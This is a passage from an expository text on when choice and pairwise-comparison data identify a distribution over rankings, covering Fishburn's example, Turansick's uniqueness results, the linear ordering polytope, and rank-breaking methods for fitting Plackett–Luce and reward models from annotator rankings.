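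| Dishes on offer | Number of such sets | Choices in D and in E |
|---|---|---|
| Both curries, with or without soup | 4 | half a, half b |
| One curry and at least one soup | 6 | everyone takes the curry |
| The two soups | 1 | half c, half d |

Only the last row needs checking. The people who choose hot soup are those who rank a≻b≻c≻d in D and those who rank b≻a≻c≻d in E, which is half of the staff in both cases.

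The choice system gives the share who prefer a to b and the share who prefer c to d, but not the share who have both preferences. Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, describes this as the heart of the problem. Developers could face the same problem if the options were detailed and terse versions of correct and flawed AI responses, instead of hot and mild curry and soup. Even unlimited picks from every subset would not show whether some annotators like detail in general, which a developer would want to know before training a separate model for them.

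If the canteen knew that its staff were either D or E, one full ranking from one person would show which. So would asking one person to choose between the curries and then between the soups, as long as their ranking didn't change between the two questions.

A choice system does determine the probability that each item is ranked first, second and so on, according to another result of Falmagne's that Ghaderi and colleagues cite. For instance, hot soup comes third for half the staff and last for the other half in both D and E. An analyst who only wants each item's average rank therefore doesn't need to know which of the distributions that fit the choice system is correct.

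### When only one distribution fits

In the diagram for Fishburn's example, half the flow reaches {c,d} through {b,c,d} and the other half through {a,c,d}. Half then leaves for {d} and half for {c}. The diagram shows the size of each stream but not which incoming stream continues as which outgoing one. Connecting them one way produces D, and the other way produces E.

Turansick proved that uniqueness fails only in this way. A path is supported if every arrow on it carries a positive amount. A distribution that fits a choice system is unique if and only if no two supported paths reach a common set by different arrows and then part again, either at that set or after some shared steps.

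Doignon and Saito restate a version of the condition in terms of rankings. For ν to be unique, any two rankings with positive weight that have the same items in their top k places, for some k, must agree on the order of those items or on the order of the rest. Two rankings can break this rule only if there are at least two items in the top k places and at least two below, which is why ν is always unique when there are only three items.

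Choices from every subset still identify some distributions over four items uniquely. If half the staff rank a≻b≻c≻d and half rank d≻c≻b≻a, the two rankings have different sets of items in their top one, top two and top three, so these choices would reveal the split exactly.

But if every ranking has positive weight, ν cannot be unique with four or more items, because the rankings include pairs like a≻b≻c≻d and b≻a≻d≻c. Turansick credits this observation to McClellon (2015) and concludes that choice data can never confirm that every ranking occurs when there are four or more candidates, although voting theory often assumes that voters may hold any ranking.

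The same problem affects Luce's model, whose strengths are all positive. A choice system that satisfies Luce's axiom determines the relative strengths, but with four or more items it always fits many distributions besides Plackett–Luce. Suppose four items are equally strong, so that Plackett–Luce gives each of the 24 rankings a weight of 1/24. Now give a weight of 1/12 to each of the 12 rankings that can be reached from a≻b≻c≻d by an even number of swaps of two items, and zero to the rest. All the choice probabilities stay the same, as they do if the other 12 rankings get the weight instead.

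Turansick shows that finding out which rankings people hold is no easier than finding out how many people hold each. Whenever more than one distribution fits a choice system, some of those distributions contain rankings that others leave out.

### How far the fitting distributions can differ

When several distributions fit, an analyst can still ask how much they differ. *Identification in Stochastic Choice* (Caradonna and Turansick, 2026) gives an example with four transport policies: high-speed rail (a), buses and subways (b), a congestion charge (c) and bike lanes (d). The example has four types of voter, and straw polls on the policies are consistent with the shares in the second column.

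| Ranking | Share | Smallest share for suburban commuters | Largest share for suburban commuters |
|---|---|---|---|
| a≻b≻c≻d | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |
| b≻a≻d≻c | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |
| a≻b≻d≻c (suburban commuters) | 3/8 | 1/4 | 5/8 |
| b≻a≻c≻d | 1/8 | 0 | 3/8 |

We can get from one column to another by taking equal weight from two rankings with the same top two policies and exchanging their lower halves. For example, a≻b≻d≻c and b≻a≻c≻d become a≻b≻c≻d and b≻a≻d≻c. The exchange can continue until one of the original rankings has no weight left. So even with unlimited polling on every subset of the policies, suburban commuters could be anywhere from 25% to 62.5% of the voters.

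Caradonna and Turansick prove that two distributions produce the same choice probabilities if and only if a finite sequence of swaps like this turns one into the other. An earlier version of the work, *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model* (Caradonna and Turansick, 2024), shows that one swap isn't always enough, with a six-item example in which two populations of three rankings each are two swaps apart.

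In practice, the theorem narrows the search for bounds. A general distribution over rankings of four policies has 23 free numbers, but in the voter example only one number, the amount swapped, can still vary.

### Counting the free numbers

Counting how many numbers each form of data can supply shows how quickly choices fall behind rankings:

| Items | Distribution over rankings | Full choice system | Pairs only |
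|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 23 | 17 | 6 |
| 5 | 119 | 49 | 10 |
| 10 | 3,628,799 | 4,097 | 45 |

A distribution over the rankings of n items has n! − 1 free numbers. In a choice system, a set of k items supplies k − 1, because its k choice probabilities add up to one. With four items, the distribution has 23 free numbers and the choice system supplies 17, of which 6 come from the six pairs, 8 from the four sets of three and 3 from the full set.

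For n items, each item belongs to 2^(n−1) sets, so there are n·2^(n−1) choice probabilities in all. Subtracting one for each of the 2^n − 1 non-empty sets leaves

n·2^(n−1) − 2^n + 1 = (n−2)·2^(n−1) + 1.

Doignon and Saito get the same number from the flow diagram by subtracting the number of points from the number of arrows and adding one. For four items, this is 32 − 16 + 1 = 17. Requiring the choices to come from some ν therefore limits the ranges of these numbers but doesn't make any of them redundant.

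With four items, a choice system leaves six independent numbers in the distribution undetermined, one for each pair of items that could take the top two places. For each pair, the choices don't determine how the order of the top two is related to the order of the bottom two, as in Fishburn's example.

### Restrictions that restore uniqueness

An analyst who wants a unique answer can rule out some rankings in advance. The best-known restriction is single-crossing, which Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu introduced into this field in 2017. The items must have a natural order, such as curries from hottest to mildest. The analyst assumes that people can be lined up too, here from those who like heat most to those who like it least. Along this line, any two curries may switch places in people's rankings at most once, from hotter first to milder first.

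*Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) gives an example from economics. If people choose between gambles by expected utility and differ only in how much they dislike risk, standard formulas for risk aversion produce single-crossing preferences.

Under this assumption, pairs alone are enough to recover ν. Suppose 70% of the staff prefer hot to medium, 65% prefer hot to mild and 60% prefer medium to mild. Each figure marks the point on the line where that pair changes places, so we can read off the rankings:

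| Part of the line | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First 60% | hot ≻ medium ≻ mild |
| Next 5% | hot ≻ mild ≻ medium |
| Next 5% | mild ≻ hot ≻ medium |
| Last 30% | mild ≻ medium ≻ hot |

But this result depends heavily on the single-crossing assumption. If all three pairs tie, the same method always returns population A, because it excludes population B from the start. In Fishburn's example, the result depends on how the analyst orders the dishes. Turansick shows that the order a, b, c, d selects D, while a, b, d, c selects E. Some choice systems also fit a distribution over rankings but don't fit any single-crossing distribution.

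Two more recent proposals avoid this last problem. In 2024, Suleymanov proposed distributions in which, once we know which items are in the top k places, the order of those items is independent of the order of the rest. Lin (2026) reports in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* that every choice system that fits some ν fits exactly one distribution of this kind. In Fishburn's example, this distribution gives each of the four rankings a weight of 1/4. Plackett–Luce also has this independence property, so Suleymanov's rule selects it whenever the choices satisfy Luce's axiom. Caradonna and Turansick offer an alternative for items with a natural order, which they call swap-progressive. It also selects exactly one distribution for every consistent choice system, and this is the single-crossing distribution when one exists.

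The drawback is that choice data can't contradict either rule, because each fits every consistent choice system. The rules are conventions for picking one distribution, and the population's true distribution may be different. Single-crossing is a riskier assumption, but choice data can show that it is wrong.

In *The limits of identification in discrete choice* (2025), Chambers and Turansick proved that an analyst can allow a maximum of (n−2)·2^(n−1) + 2 rankings of n items and still be sure of a unique answer. This is one more than the number of free numbers in a choice system. It comes to 18 of the 24 rankings of four items and 50 of the 120 rankings of five. With nine items, the analyst has to exclude more than 99.5% of the rankings. Single-crossing excludes far more rankings than uniqueness requires. Under this condition, each of the n(n−1)/2 pairs can change places only once, so at most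 seven rankings of four items are allowed.

Chambers and Turansick also give a test that reaches their maximum. Within any group of allowed rankings, at least one ranking must have an arrow in the flow diagram that no other ranking in the group uses. The amount on that arrow is the ranking's weight. The analyst subtracts this weight along the ranking's whole path, then repeats the step with the remaining rankings. Every set of allowed rankings that passes the test gives unique answers, but some sets that fail it also do.

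### Choices between lotteries

Some kinds of items also make ν easier to recover. Gul and Pesendorfer showed in 2006 that choices determine the distribution of preferences uniquely if the items are lotteries over money and everyone maximizes expected utility.

The case of three prizes, say $0, $50 and $100, shows why. We can set a person's utility at 0 for $0 and 1 for $100, so the only unknown is u, the utility of $50. If everyone chooses between $50 for certain and $100 with probability t, those who take the $50 have u greater than t. Varying t from 0 to 1 therefore traces out the whole distribution of u.

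With more prizes there are several unknown utilities, and choices between nearby lotteries reveal the distribution of every weighted sum of them. These distributions determine the joint distribution of the utilities, by a theorem of Cramér and Wold. Lin, who gives this proof, points out that comparing one fixed lottery with others is enough. So pairwise data identify the whole distribution of preferences under expected utility, though they don't for rankings in general. But the analyst needs choice probabilities for a continuous range of lotteries.

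Real people often violate expected utility, so Lin asks how much of the uniqueness result holds under weaker assumptions. It still holds if people are also averse to disappointment, which adds one number per person for how heavily they weigh outcomes worse than the lottery's overall value. In weighted expected utility, another well-known generalization, ν is unique with three prizes but not with four or more. Both models are fairly close to expected utility and describe each person with a few numbers, so neither of these properties guarantees that ν is unique.

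### When some sets are missing

Ten items make 1,013 sets of two or more. Few studies observe choices from all of them, but the missing sets sometimes add no information. Turansick shows that an analyst can work down from the full set and observe only the sets that the flow reaches. In Fishburn's example, everyone picks a or b from the full set, so the next sets to observe are {b,c,d} and {a,c,d}. Anyone who reaches {c,d} does so through one of these. Choices from the four sets determine the choices from the other seven, but they still don't separate D from E.

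Without such a pattern, the analyst may be unable to calculate some of the Block–Marschak polynomials. In the 1970s McFadden and Richter found a different test, published in 1990, that works for any collection of sets. The analyst lists some choices, such as "a from {a,b,c}" and "b from {a,b}", and works out the most that a single ranking could produce. The observed probabilities of the listed choices must not add up to more than that number. No ranking produces both choices in this example, so the limit is 1. In the canteen where the share of hot rose from 50% to 60%, the probabilities add up to 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the test rejects the data. A list may repeat a choice any number of times, so there are infinitely many lists to check.

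In other cases, the sets are known but some of the choices aren't. A government may know from ticket sales how many people take the bus or the train, but not how many of the others drive and how many walk. Kono, Saito and Sandroni (2024), in *Axiomatization of random utility models with missing data*, found a complete list of conditions for this kind of data, none of them redundant. They warn that researchers who merge all the unobserved options into one "outside option" ignore some of these conditions. Liao, Saito and Sandroni (2025), in *Random Utility with Aggregation*, study when data with merged categories fit any distribution over rankings.

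Assuming that the choices come from some ν can also narrow the possible values of missing choice shares. Kono and colleagues used data from an experiment in which 141 people chose from every subset of five lotteries, six times each. They hid the choice shares of two lotteries and calculated the range of possible shares for one of them. Without any model, that share could be anything from zero to the total not taken by the three visible lotteries. Requiring the choices to come from some ν made the range much narrower, especially for the larger sets. The researchers had first adjusted the data so that some ν fitted them exactly, so the exercise measures how much the assumption narrows the range, not how well it would predict the original choices.

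Data for training reward models usually have far larger gaps. Ziegler and colleagues asked annotators for the best of four responses, which covers one of the 11 possible sets. With unlimited answers about the same four responses, that question would give only three of the 17 free numbers in the choice system, and asking about all six pairs would give six. Full rankings of the four responses, the format OpenAI chose for InstructGPT, would give all 23 free numbers in ν.

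## What pairwise probabilities alone leave open

Many studies and annotation tasks offer people only two items at a time. Since the 1950s, researchers have asked which sets of pair probabilities a distribution over rankings can produce. Later they also asked how much they could infer from those probabilities about choices from larger sets. The first question is harder when the data cover only pairs. Falmagne's theorem gives a complete test for choices from every subset, but nobody has found a practical test for pairs that works for any number of items.

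### Majority cycles and the triangle condition

Let p(a,b) be the probability that a beats b. Suppose most canteen staff prefer hot curry (a) to medium (b), most prefer medium to mild (c), and most prefer mild to hot. This can happen even if each person has a consistent ranking, but consistent rankings limit how large the three majorities can be.

A ranking that puts a above b and b above c also puts a above c. No ranking therefore agrees with all three of the verdicts "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a", and the most it can agree with is two. The average number of these verdicts that a person agrees with is the sum of the three probabilities, so

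p(a,b) + p(b,c) + p(c,a) ≤ 2.

This is the triangle condition. Applied to the same cycle in the opposite direction, it simplifies to p(a,c) ≤ p(a,b) + p(b,c), which has the same form as the rule that no side of a triangle is longer than the sum of the other two.

A cycle in which every majority is 65% satisfies the condition, since the sum is 1.95. A canteen with 60 staff could produce it like this:

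| Ranking | Staff |
|---|---|
| a≻b≻c | 19 |
| b≻c≻a | 19 |
| c≻a≻b | 19 |
| c≻b≻a | 1 |
| a≻c≻b | 1 |
| b≻a≻c | 1 |

Hot beats medium for 19 + 19 + 1 = 39 of the 60 people, or 65%, and the other two counts are also 39. For all three verdicts to reach 70%, each would need 42 supporters, or 126 in total. But each person can agree with at most two verdicts, so there can be at most 120. The limit also applies to a single person who draws a new ranking from ν for each question.

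The construction comes from *RUMs from Head-to-Head Contests* (Almanza, Chierichetti and colleagues, 2022). Mixing the first three rankings in equal shares gives a cycle in which each item beats the next with probability 2/3. Adding their reverses to the mix can lower that probability to any value down to 1/3.

A 70% cycle in a small sample is weak evidence that the true sum exceeds the limit. With 100 answers for each pair, the sum of the three shares has a standard error of about 0.08, so 2.1 is only slightly more than one standard error above the limit. With 1,000 answers for each pair, it is four standard errors above.

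Longer cycles allow larger majorities. If we take a ranking of ten items and repeatedly move the top item to the bottom, we get ten rankings. In a population that holds them in equal shares, each item beats the next one in the original ranking with probability 90%, and the last beats the first with the same probability. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the pairs would give the ten items equal scores and predict a probability of 50% for every pair.

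### The linear ordering polytope

With three items, we can plot the probabilities p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(c,a) as a point in a cube. At each of the cube's eight corners, everyone agrees about every pair. Six corners correspond to the six rankings, and the other two correspond to cycles, which no ranking can produce. Any population's point is the average of the six ranking corners, weighted by each ranking's share of the population.

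The set of all such averages is the cube with its two cyclic corners cut off, and the triangle condition describes the two cuts. The remaining solid has eight triangular faces and two-thirds of the cube's volume. Populations A and B, in which every pair ties, are both at its centre.

The possible pair probabilities for a given number of items form the linear ordering polytope. A polytope is a solid with flat faces in any number of dimensions, and for ten items this one has 45 dimensions, one for each pair. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) credits Block and Marschak with showing in 1960 that random utility models of pairwise choice produce exactly the points in this polytope.

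Each face gives one condition that the pair probabilities must satisfy. Up to five items, the only faces come from the triangle conditions and from the requirement that every probability lie between 0 and 1. From six items onwards there are others:

| Items | Triangle conditions and limits of 0 and 1 | All faces |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | 70 | 910 |
| 7 | 112 | 87,472 |
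| 8 | 168 | at least 488,602,996 |

The last figure is a count by Christof and Reinelt from 1996, which *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) reports.

An example shows what goes wrong with six options. Suppose a canteen serves curry, soup and stew, each either fresh or reheated. All the staff prefer any fresh dish to a reheated version of a different dish. But for each dish, half of them prefer it reheated. They also split evenly on every other pair.

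Every group of three dishes satisfies the triangle condition, yet no population could have these preferences. Someone who prefers both curry and soup reheated would have to rank reheated curry above fresh curry, fresh curry above reheated soup, reheated soup above fresh soup, and fresh soup above reheated curry, which is a cycle. The same is true for any two of the dishes, so the groups who prefer curry, soup and stew reheated cannot overlap. But each group contains half the staff, so together they would make up 150% of the staff.

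With only curry and soup, the two halves would add up to 100%, so there would be no contradiction. This kind of conflict therefore needs six items, three dishes in two versions each. Listing all 40 faces for five items confirms that no other kind of conflict appears with fewer items.

### Why the test is hard

As Doignon and Saito recount, Fishburn and Falmagne showed in *Binary choice probabilities and rankings* (1989) that no finite set of simple conditions is enough for every number of items. Adding items may therefore always require new kinds of condition.

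An analyst can prove that a set of pair probabilities is impossible by giving each verdict a weight and showing that the weighted sum of the probabilities is higher than the total weight of the verdicts any single ranking can agree with. In the canteen with reheated food, the relevant verdicts, each with weight 1, are the three for a reheated dish over the same dish fresh and the six for a fresh dish over a different reheated one. A ranking can agree with at most seven of these nine verdicts, but their probabilities add up to 7.5.

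The linear ordering problem is to find the highest total that a ranking can reach for given weights, and it is NP-hard. A fast test of whether a point lies in the polytope could be turned into a fast method for solving this problem. *Random ordering models and flow polytopes*, a talk by Doignon and Saito, therefore calls an efficient description of the polytope infeasible unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

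Falmagne's test avoids this difficulty because the system of choice probabilities is so large. Ten items require 5,120 Block–Marschak polynomials, but the analyst has a similar number of choice probabilities to calculate them from. Pairwise comparisons of ten items give only 45 probabilities, which must satisfy an enormous number of conditions.

### One object behind pairs, choices and rankings

Zhang (2004), in *Binary choice, subset choice, random utility, and ranking*, uses a different solid, the permutahedron, to connect the three forms of data. With three items, the best item in a ranking gets 3 points, the next 2 and the last 1, and these points are the ranking's coordinates. The six rankings are the corners of a regular hexagon. With four items, the 24 rankings are the corners of a solid with square and hexagonal faces. A population's position is the average of its members' positions,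 so its coordinates are the average points for each item.

Pairwise probabilities determine each item's average rank, though not how often it comes first. If an item gets one point for last place, two for the next place up, and so on, its average number of points is one plus the sum of its probabilities of beating each of the other items. This is its Borda score on a different scale.

For three items, we can picture the step from pairs to points by looking at the cube along the line between its two cyclic corners. From there, the cube's outline is a hexagon, with the six rankings at its corners and both cycles at its centre. The 65% cycle also lands at the centre, because each curry wins 65% of the time against one rival and 35% against the other. Populations A and B land there too.

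Choices from subsets lead to the same hexagon. The arrows in the flow diagram for Falmagne's theorem are the edges of a cube whose corners are the subsets. The earlier an item leaves on a ranking's path, the higher its rank, so the average position along the path gives the rank of every item.

A distribution over rankings determines the choice system, which determines the pairwise probabilities, which in turn determine the position in the permutahedron. For four items, these have 23, 17, 6 and 3 free parameters, respectively.

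### How far pairs restrict first choices

Even when pairs don't determine a share, they can set limits on it, as with the range from zero to one half for medium's share when all three curries tie. That range arises because the ties force every ranking to be exactly as common as its reverse. People who don't rank medium in the middle must therefore put it first and last equally often, so

share whose first choice is b = ½ × (1 − share who rank b in the middle).

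Population A gives the lower end of the range, and an even split between b≻a≻c and c≻a≻b gives the upper end. Mixing the two populations gives every value in between.

The range is narrower when the pairs are less evenly balanced. Take the pair probabilities from the earlier Plackett–Luce example with strengths 4, 2 and 1, where a beats b two times in three, b beats c equally often, and a beats c four times in five:

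| Curry | Smallest share of first choices | Plackett–Luce prediction | Largest share of first choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot (a) | 46.7% | 57.1% | 66.7% |
| Medium (b) | 13.3% | 28.6% | 33.3% |
| Mild (c) | 0% | 14.3% | 20.0% |

A canteen that plans with the Plackett–Luce figures is relying on the model's assumptions to narrow each range to a single value. The pairwise probabilities alone are consistent with nobody picking mild when all three are offered.

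Pairwise probabilities narrow down the distribution of rankings most near the faces of the polytope. In the 65% cycle, the share of people who rank b first must be between 30% and 35%. If each majority in the cycle is 2/3, only one distribution fits, because everyone's ranking has to agree with exactly two of the three majorities.

Linear programming, a standard method for maximizing or minimizing a sum under linear constraints, gives such ranges in general. The unknowns are the weights of the rankings in ν, which must be nonnegative, add up to one, and reproduce the observed pair probabilities. The range runs from the smallest to the largest total weight that the rankings with b first can have under these constraints. If no weights satisfy the constraints, the pair probabilities lie outside the polytope.

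The same program can bound the share of people who hold any particular ranking, or who like b least. Sher, Fox and colleagues, in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings over Discrete Choices*, apply this method to people's product choices from different budget sets. They find that ν is not unique even when they assume people prefer products with better characteristics.

### Fitting rankings to head-to-head results

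The program is hard to solve because it has so many unknowns, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for only 20 items. Almanza and colleagues found a way to work with a small part of it at a time. Their practical algorithm starts with one ranking and finds the weights that best fit the observed pairs. It then searches for another ranking that would improve the fit, adds it and refits the weights, repeating until it finds no such ranking.

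Each search is a version of the linear ordering problem, so the team uses approximations. A second, more theoretical algorithm is guaranteed to run in polynomial time and return a distribution whose average error over the pairs is close to the minimum. A similar guarantee for the largest error on any single pair is unlikely, because minimizing that error is NP-hard.

Even on the data set with the worst fit, the fitted probabilities differed from the observed ones by only about 0.1 percentage points on average, and the data sets based on elections were fitted exactly. The exact fits are less impressive if the pair counts come from ballots that ranked every candidate, because those ballots are themselves a distribution over rankings. For one data set with 35 items, the team could prove that its fit was the best possible. This required an exact solution to a linear ordering problem with 28 items,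 which took less than a minute to find. For another data set, with 100 items, an exact solution was infeasible.

Almanza and colleagues suggest that the fitted rankings could be used to segment the population and can predict choices from larger sets. Both uses call for caution, because even a perfect fit to the pairs doesn't show whether the algorithm has found population A or population B.

### From small sets to large ones

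Pairs are the smallest case of the problem of predicting choices from large sets when people have only chosen from small ones. Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins, in *Discrete Choice, Permutations, and Reconstruction* (2018), analyse a simple method that predicts choices from K items by averaging the choice shares from every subset of k items. The prediction puts at most a fraction 1 − k/K of the choices on the wrong items. With pairs, this maximum is a third of the choices from three items, half from four and 80% from ten.

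For four items, no method that uses only pairs can guarantee a smaller error. We can adapt an example from the 2018 paper to two curries and two soups. In population F, everyone ranks one curry first and the other last, with the soups in between. In population G, everyone ranks one soup first and the other last, with the curries in between. If the order within each kind of dish is random, every pair ties in both populations. When all four dishes are available, F buys only curry and G buys only soup. A forecast of 25% for each dish therefore assigns half of the purchases to the wrong kind of dish in both populations, and any forecast that does better for one population does worse for the other.

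Larger sets have the same problem. With 1,024 items, two populations can make identical choices from every set of up to ten items and still have no favourites in common.

*Tight Bounds for Learning RUMs from Small Slates* (Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues, 2024) shows that to predict each item's share of the choices from any set to within a small fixed error, an analyst needs choices from sets of up to about √n items, multiplied by a constant that depends on the error, where n is the total number of items. An item is someone's favourite if it beats all the others, and the analyst can approximate the probability that all these wins occur together from the probabilities that smaller groups of them do. Groups of about √n are large enough. With much smaller sets, the analyst may be unable to tell whether an item is the favourite of nearly everyone or of almost nobody. Because of the constant,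 sets of ten are not necessarily enough for 100 items.

The analyst also needs choice probabilities from smaller sets. Suppose there are 100 items, ten of them special. Each person ranks a randomly chosen special item first, then the 90 ordinary items in random order, and then the other nine special items. In every set of exactly ten items, each item is chosen 10% of the time, just as it would be if all rankings of the 100 items were equally common. Yet nobody ranks an ordinary item first. Choices from pairs would reveal the difference, because an ordinary item beats a special one 90% of the time rather than 50%.

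Predicting every choice exactly is much more demanding, and the number of sets needed can grow like 2ⁿ for n items. Far fewer are enough if the population has only a few different rankings. For ten rankings of 20 items, the 2018 method needs at most 200 sets instead of about a million. Like Turansick's method, it works down from the full set, so it can't be used when people only compare pairs.

Assumptions about the utilities can instead reduce the size of the choice sets needed. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) assumes that utilities are jointly normal, as Thurstone did, and allows them to be correlated. Pairwise probabilities still fit infinitely many patterns of correlation, but best-of-three choices determine the utilities' averages and correlations for any number of items, up to changes of scale and shifts that don't affect choices.

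## From 2013: turning rankings and choices into pairs to train a model

Many methods for fitting scores accept only pairwise results. An analyst who has rankings or choices can use these methods by first turning each answer into pairs, a step known as rank breaking. Whether the fitted scores are right depends on which pairs the analyst keeps and on whether the Plackett–Luce model describes the people who answered. Developers of language models convert their data in the same way, so the choice of pairs also affects what a reward model learns.

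### Three ways to break an answer

Suppose an annotator ranks four responses b≻a≻c≻d.

**Full breaking** keeps every pair in the ranking. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) uses this ranking as its example and breaks it into six pairs: b≻a, b≻c, b≻d, a≻c, a≻d and c≻d. If the annotator orders only the top m of k responses, full breaking gives m(2k−m−1)/2 pairs, so ordering the top two of four gives five.

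**Adjacent breaking** keeps only the pairs of neighbours in the ranking, here b≻a, a≻c and c≻d. This seems a sensible way to use fewer pairs, because the other three follow from these.

**Winner against losers** keeps b≻a, b≻c and b≻d. These are the only pairs available if the annotator picked only the best of the four. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024), a paper on deciding which products to offer, splits customers' choices into pairs this way.

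### Which breakings work under Plackett–Luce

A breaking is consistent if the scores fitted to its pairs approach the true scores as the number of answers grows. In 2013, Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues showed in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* that under Plackett–Luce, full breaking is consistent, but adjacent breaking is consistent only if all the items are equally strong.

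The canteen example with strengths 4, 2 and 1 for hot (a), medium (b) and mild (c) shows the difference. Among 105 people who follow the model exactly, the three breakings give these results:

| Pair | True odds | All pairs | Winner against losers | Adjacent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 2:1 | 70:35 | 60:30 | 50:29 |
| b over c | 2:1 | 70:35 | 30:15 | 46:25 |
| a over c | 4:1 | 84:21 | 60:15 | 44:16 |

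Adjacent breaking makes the curries look too similar because it discards every comparison between first and last place, which are the most lopsided. Between hot and mild, the discarded comparisons favour hot by 40 to 5.

Winner-against-loser pairs work because of Luce's formula. Hot is the first choice of 60 people and medium of 30, so the odds are 2 to 1, and IIA guarantees the same odds when only hot and medium are on offer. Second place is likewise a choice from the items that remain without the top one, so pairing the second item with each item below it also gives the right odds.

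Azari Soufiani's doctoral thesis, *Revisiting Random Utility Models* (2014), proves that a breaking is consistent under Plackett–Luce if and only if it compares the item in each place with either all the lower items or none of them. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014) published this line of work in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*.

The main reason for breaking rankings into pairs was speed. With m items and n rankings, the standard maximum-likelihood algorithm takes on the order of m³n steps per iteration, while counting all the pairs takes m²n steps once. On simulated Plackett–Luce data, full breaking estimated the strengths about as accurately as the standard algorithm. On 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, full breaking did worse than the standard algorithm, and adjacent breaking did not converge to the right answer. The sushi test favoured maximum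 likelihood, because Azari Soufiani and colleagues treated the maximum-likelihood estimate from the full data as the truth. They suspect the gap arose because Plackett–Luce fits the sushi data badly.

Answers that are neither full rankings nor simple picks are harder to handle. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) considers people who reveal only part of an order, for example by naming the item in tenth place and the unordered set of nine above it. Computing the likelihood of one such answer requires adding up the probabilities of all 9! = 362,880 orders of the top nine. Breaking the answer into pairs avoids this sum, but using every available pair gives scores that stay wrong however many people answer. To avoid this error, the analyst can compare the tenth item with those below it, but not with the nine above. The simplest case of the problem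 is asking people which item they like least, because their answers violate IIA even when Plackett–Luce holds.

Khetan and Oh also work out a weight for each pair, which is one divided by the number of items ranked below the pair's winner. In a ranking of four responses, the three comparisons that involve the top response each get a weight of 1/3, the two between the second response and those below it each get 1/2, and the last comparison gets 1. The weights at each stage of the ranking add up to 1, so each stage counts as one choice, however many pairs it produces. In simulations where people ranked their favourites among 128 items, scores fitted with these weights were as accurate as maximum-likelihood scores and more accurate than scores fitted with equal weights.

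### What happens when the model is wrong

With enough rankings, full breaking of full rankings gives the true pair probabilities of any distribution ν, whether or not it is Plackett–Luce. Each ranking orders every pair, so the share of comparisons between x and y that x wins is the share of people who rank x above y. A Bradley–Terry model may still fit those probabilities badly, as it does when they form a cycle, but the breaking does not distort them.

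Winner-against-loser pairs lack this protection. In population A, half the staff rank the curries from hot to mild and half from mild to hot. When they choose from all three, the first half pick hot, which gives the pairs a≻b and a≻c, and the second half pick mild, which gives c≻a and c≻b. The data contain a≻b many times but never b≻a, so an analyst would conclude that everyone prefers hot to medium, when only half do.

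Whether a comparison is missing depends on the person's preferences. A person's pick shows whether they prefer hot or medium only if they pick one of the two. In population A, everyone who prefers medium to hot likes mild even more, so they pick mild and their preference for medium over hot goes unrecorded.

More answers make the analyst more certain of the wrong win rate. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* shows that, under Plackett–Luce, after 1,000 choices won by either of two items, the estimated win rate between them has a less than 0.7% chance of being at least five percentage points too high. In population A, 1,000 such choices would put hot's estimated win rate over medium at exactly 100%.

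Using the formula for choices from a set, instead of breaking each choice into pairs, doesn't reduce the error. The error comes from assuming independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which both methods do. If everyone chooses from the same set, both give each item a strength proportional to its share of the choices.

Changing the noise in a random utility model can make some breakings inconsistent. With the reversed Gumbel noise described earlier, the pair probabilities still follow Bradley–Terry, but hot, medium and mild get 64, 30 and 11 of the 105 first choices. Winner-against-loser pairs would then put the odds of medium over mild at 30:11 instead of 2:1. Under this model, a consistent breaking has to compare an item with everything *above* it. Azari Soufiani proves that full breaking is the only consistent breaking when the noise is normal, as in Thurstone's model. An analyst who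 has full rankings and doubts the model therefore has good reason to keep all the pairs and weight them equally.

### Rankings in language-model training

For InstructGPT, OpenAI's annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking gives 6 to 36 pairs, and OpenAI trained the reward model on all of them. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compared this approach with fitting the Plackett–Luce probability of the whole ranking, known as the K-wise likelihood.

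For a ranking a≻b≻c, the K-wise likelihood multiplies the probabilities of two successive choices. The split version multiplies three Bradley–Terry probabilities, for a over b, a over c and b over c, as if three different people had each made one comparison.

But the three verdicts from one ranking are not independent. An annotator who ranks a above b and b above c must also rank a above c. If a different person judged each pair and the three responses were equally good, a would beat c only half the time, whatever the other two verdicts were. An annotator's mood or unusual taste also affects every pair in their ranking, so one odd ranking of nine responses can add many odd pairs to the data.

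Zhu and colleagues prove that both versions approach the true scores if Plackett–Luce is correct and the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response. The second condition amounts to training only the last layer of the reward model. The K-wise version has the smaller error in large samples. Their guarantee for finite samples is worse for the K-wise version as the number of responses grows, but they attribute this to a loose proof.

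Their theorem doesn't say how large the difference is. If all the responses are equally good and Plackett–Luce holds, we can calculate how many independent comparisons of random pairs would give equally accurate scores:

| Responses shown | Pairs in the ranking | Value of ranking, split into pairs | Value of ranking, K-wise likelihood | Value of one pick of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
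| 7 | 21 | 7.9 | 8.8 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 36 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 1.8 |

Splitting a ranking into pairs therefore loses only about 6% of the information with four responses and about 12% with nine. The greater danger is treating the 36 pairs from nine responses as independent observations, which would make the reported standard errors 45% too small. The table also shows that picking the best of nine responses gives much less information than ranking them. The pick splits into eight pairs but gives less information than two independent comparisons.

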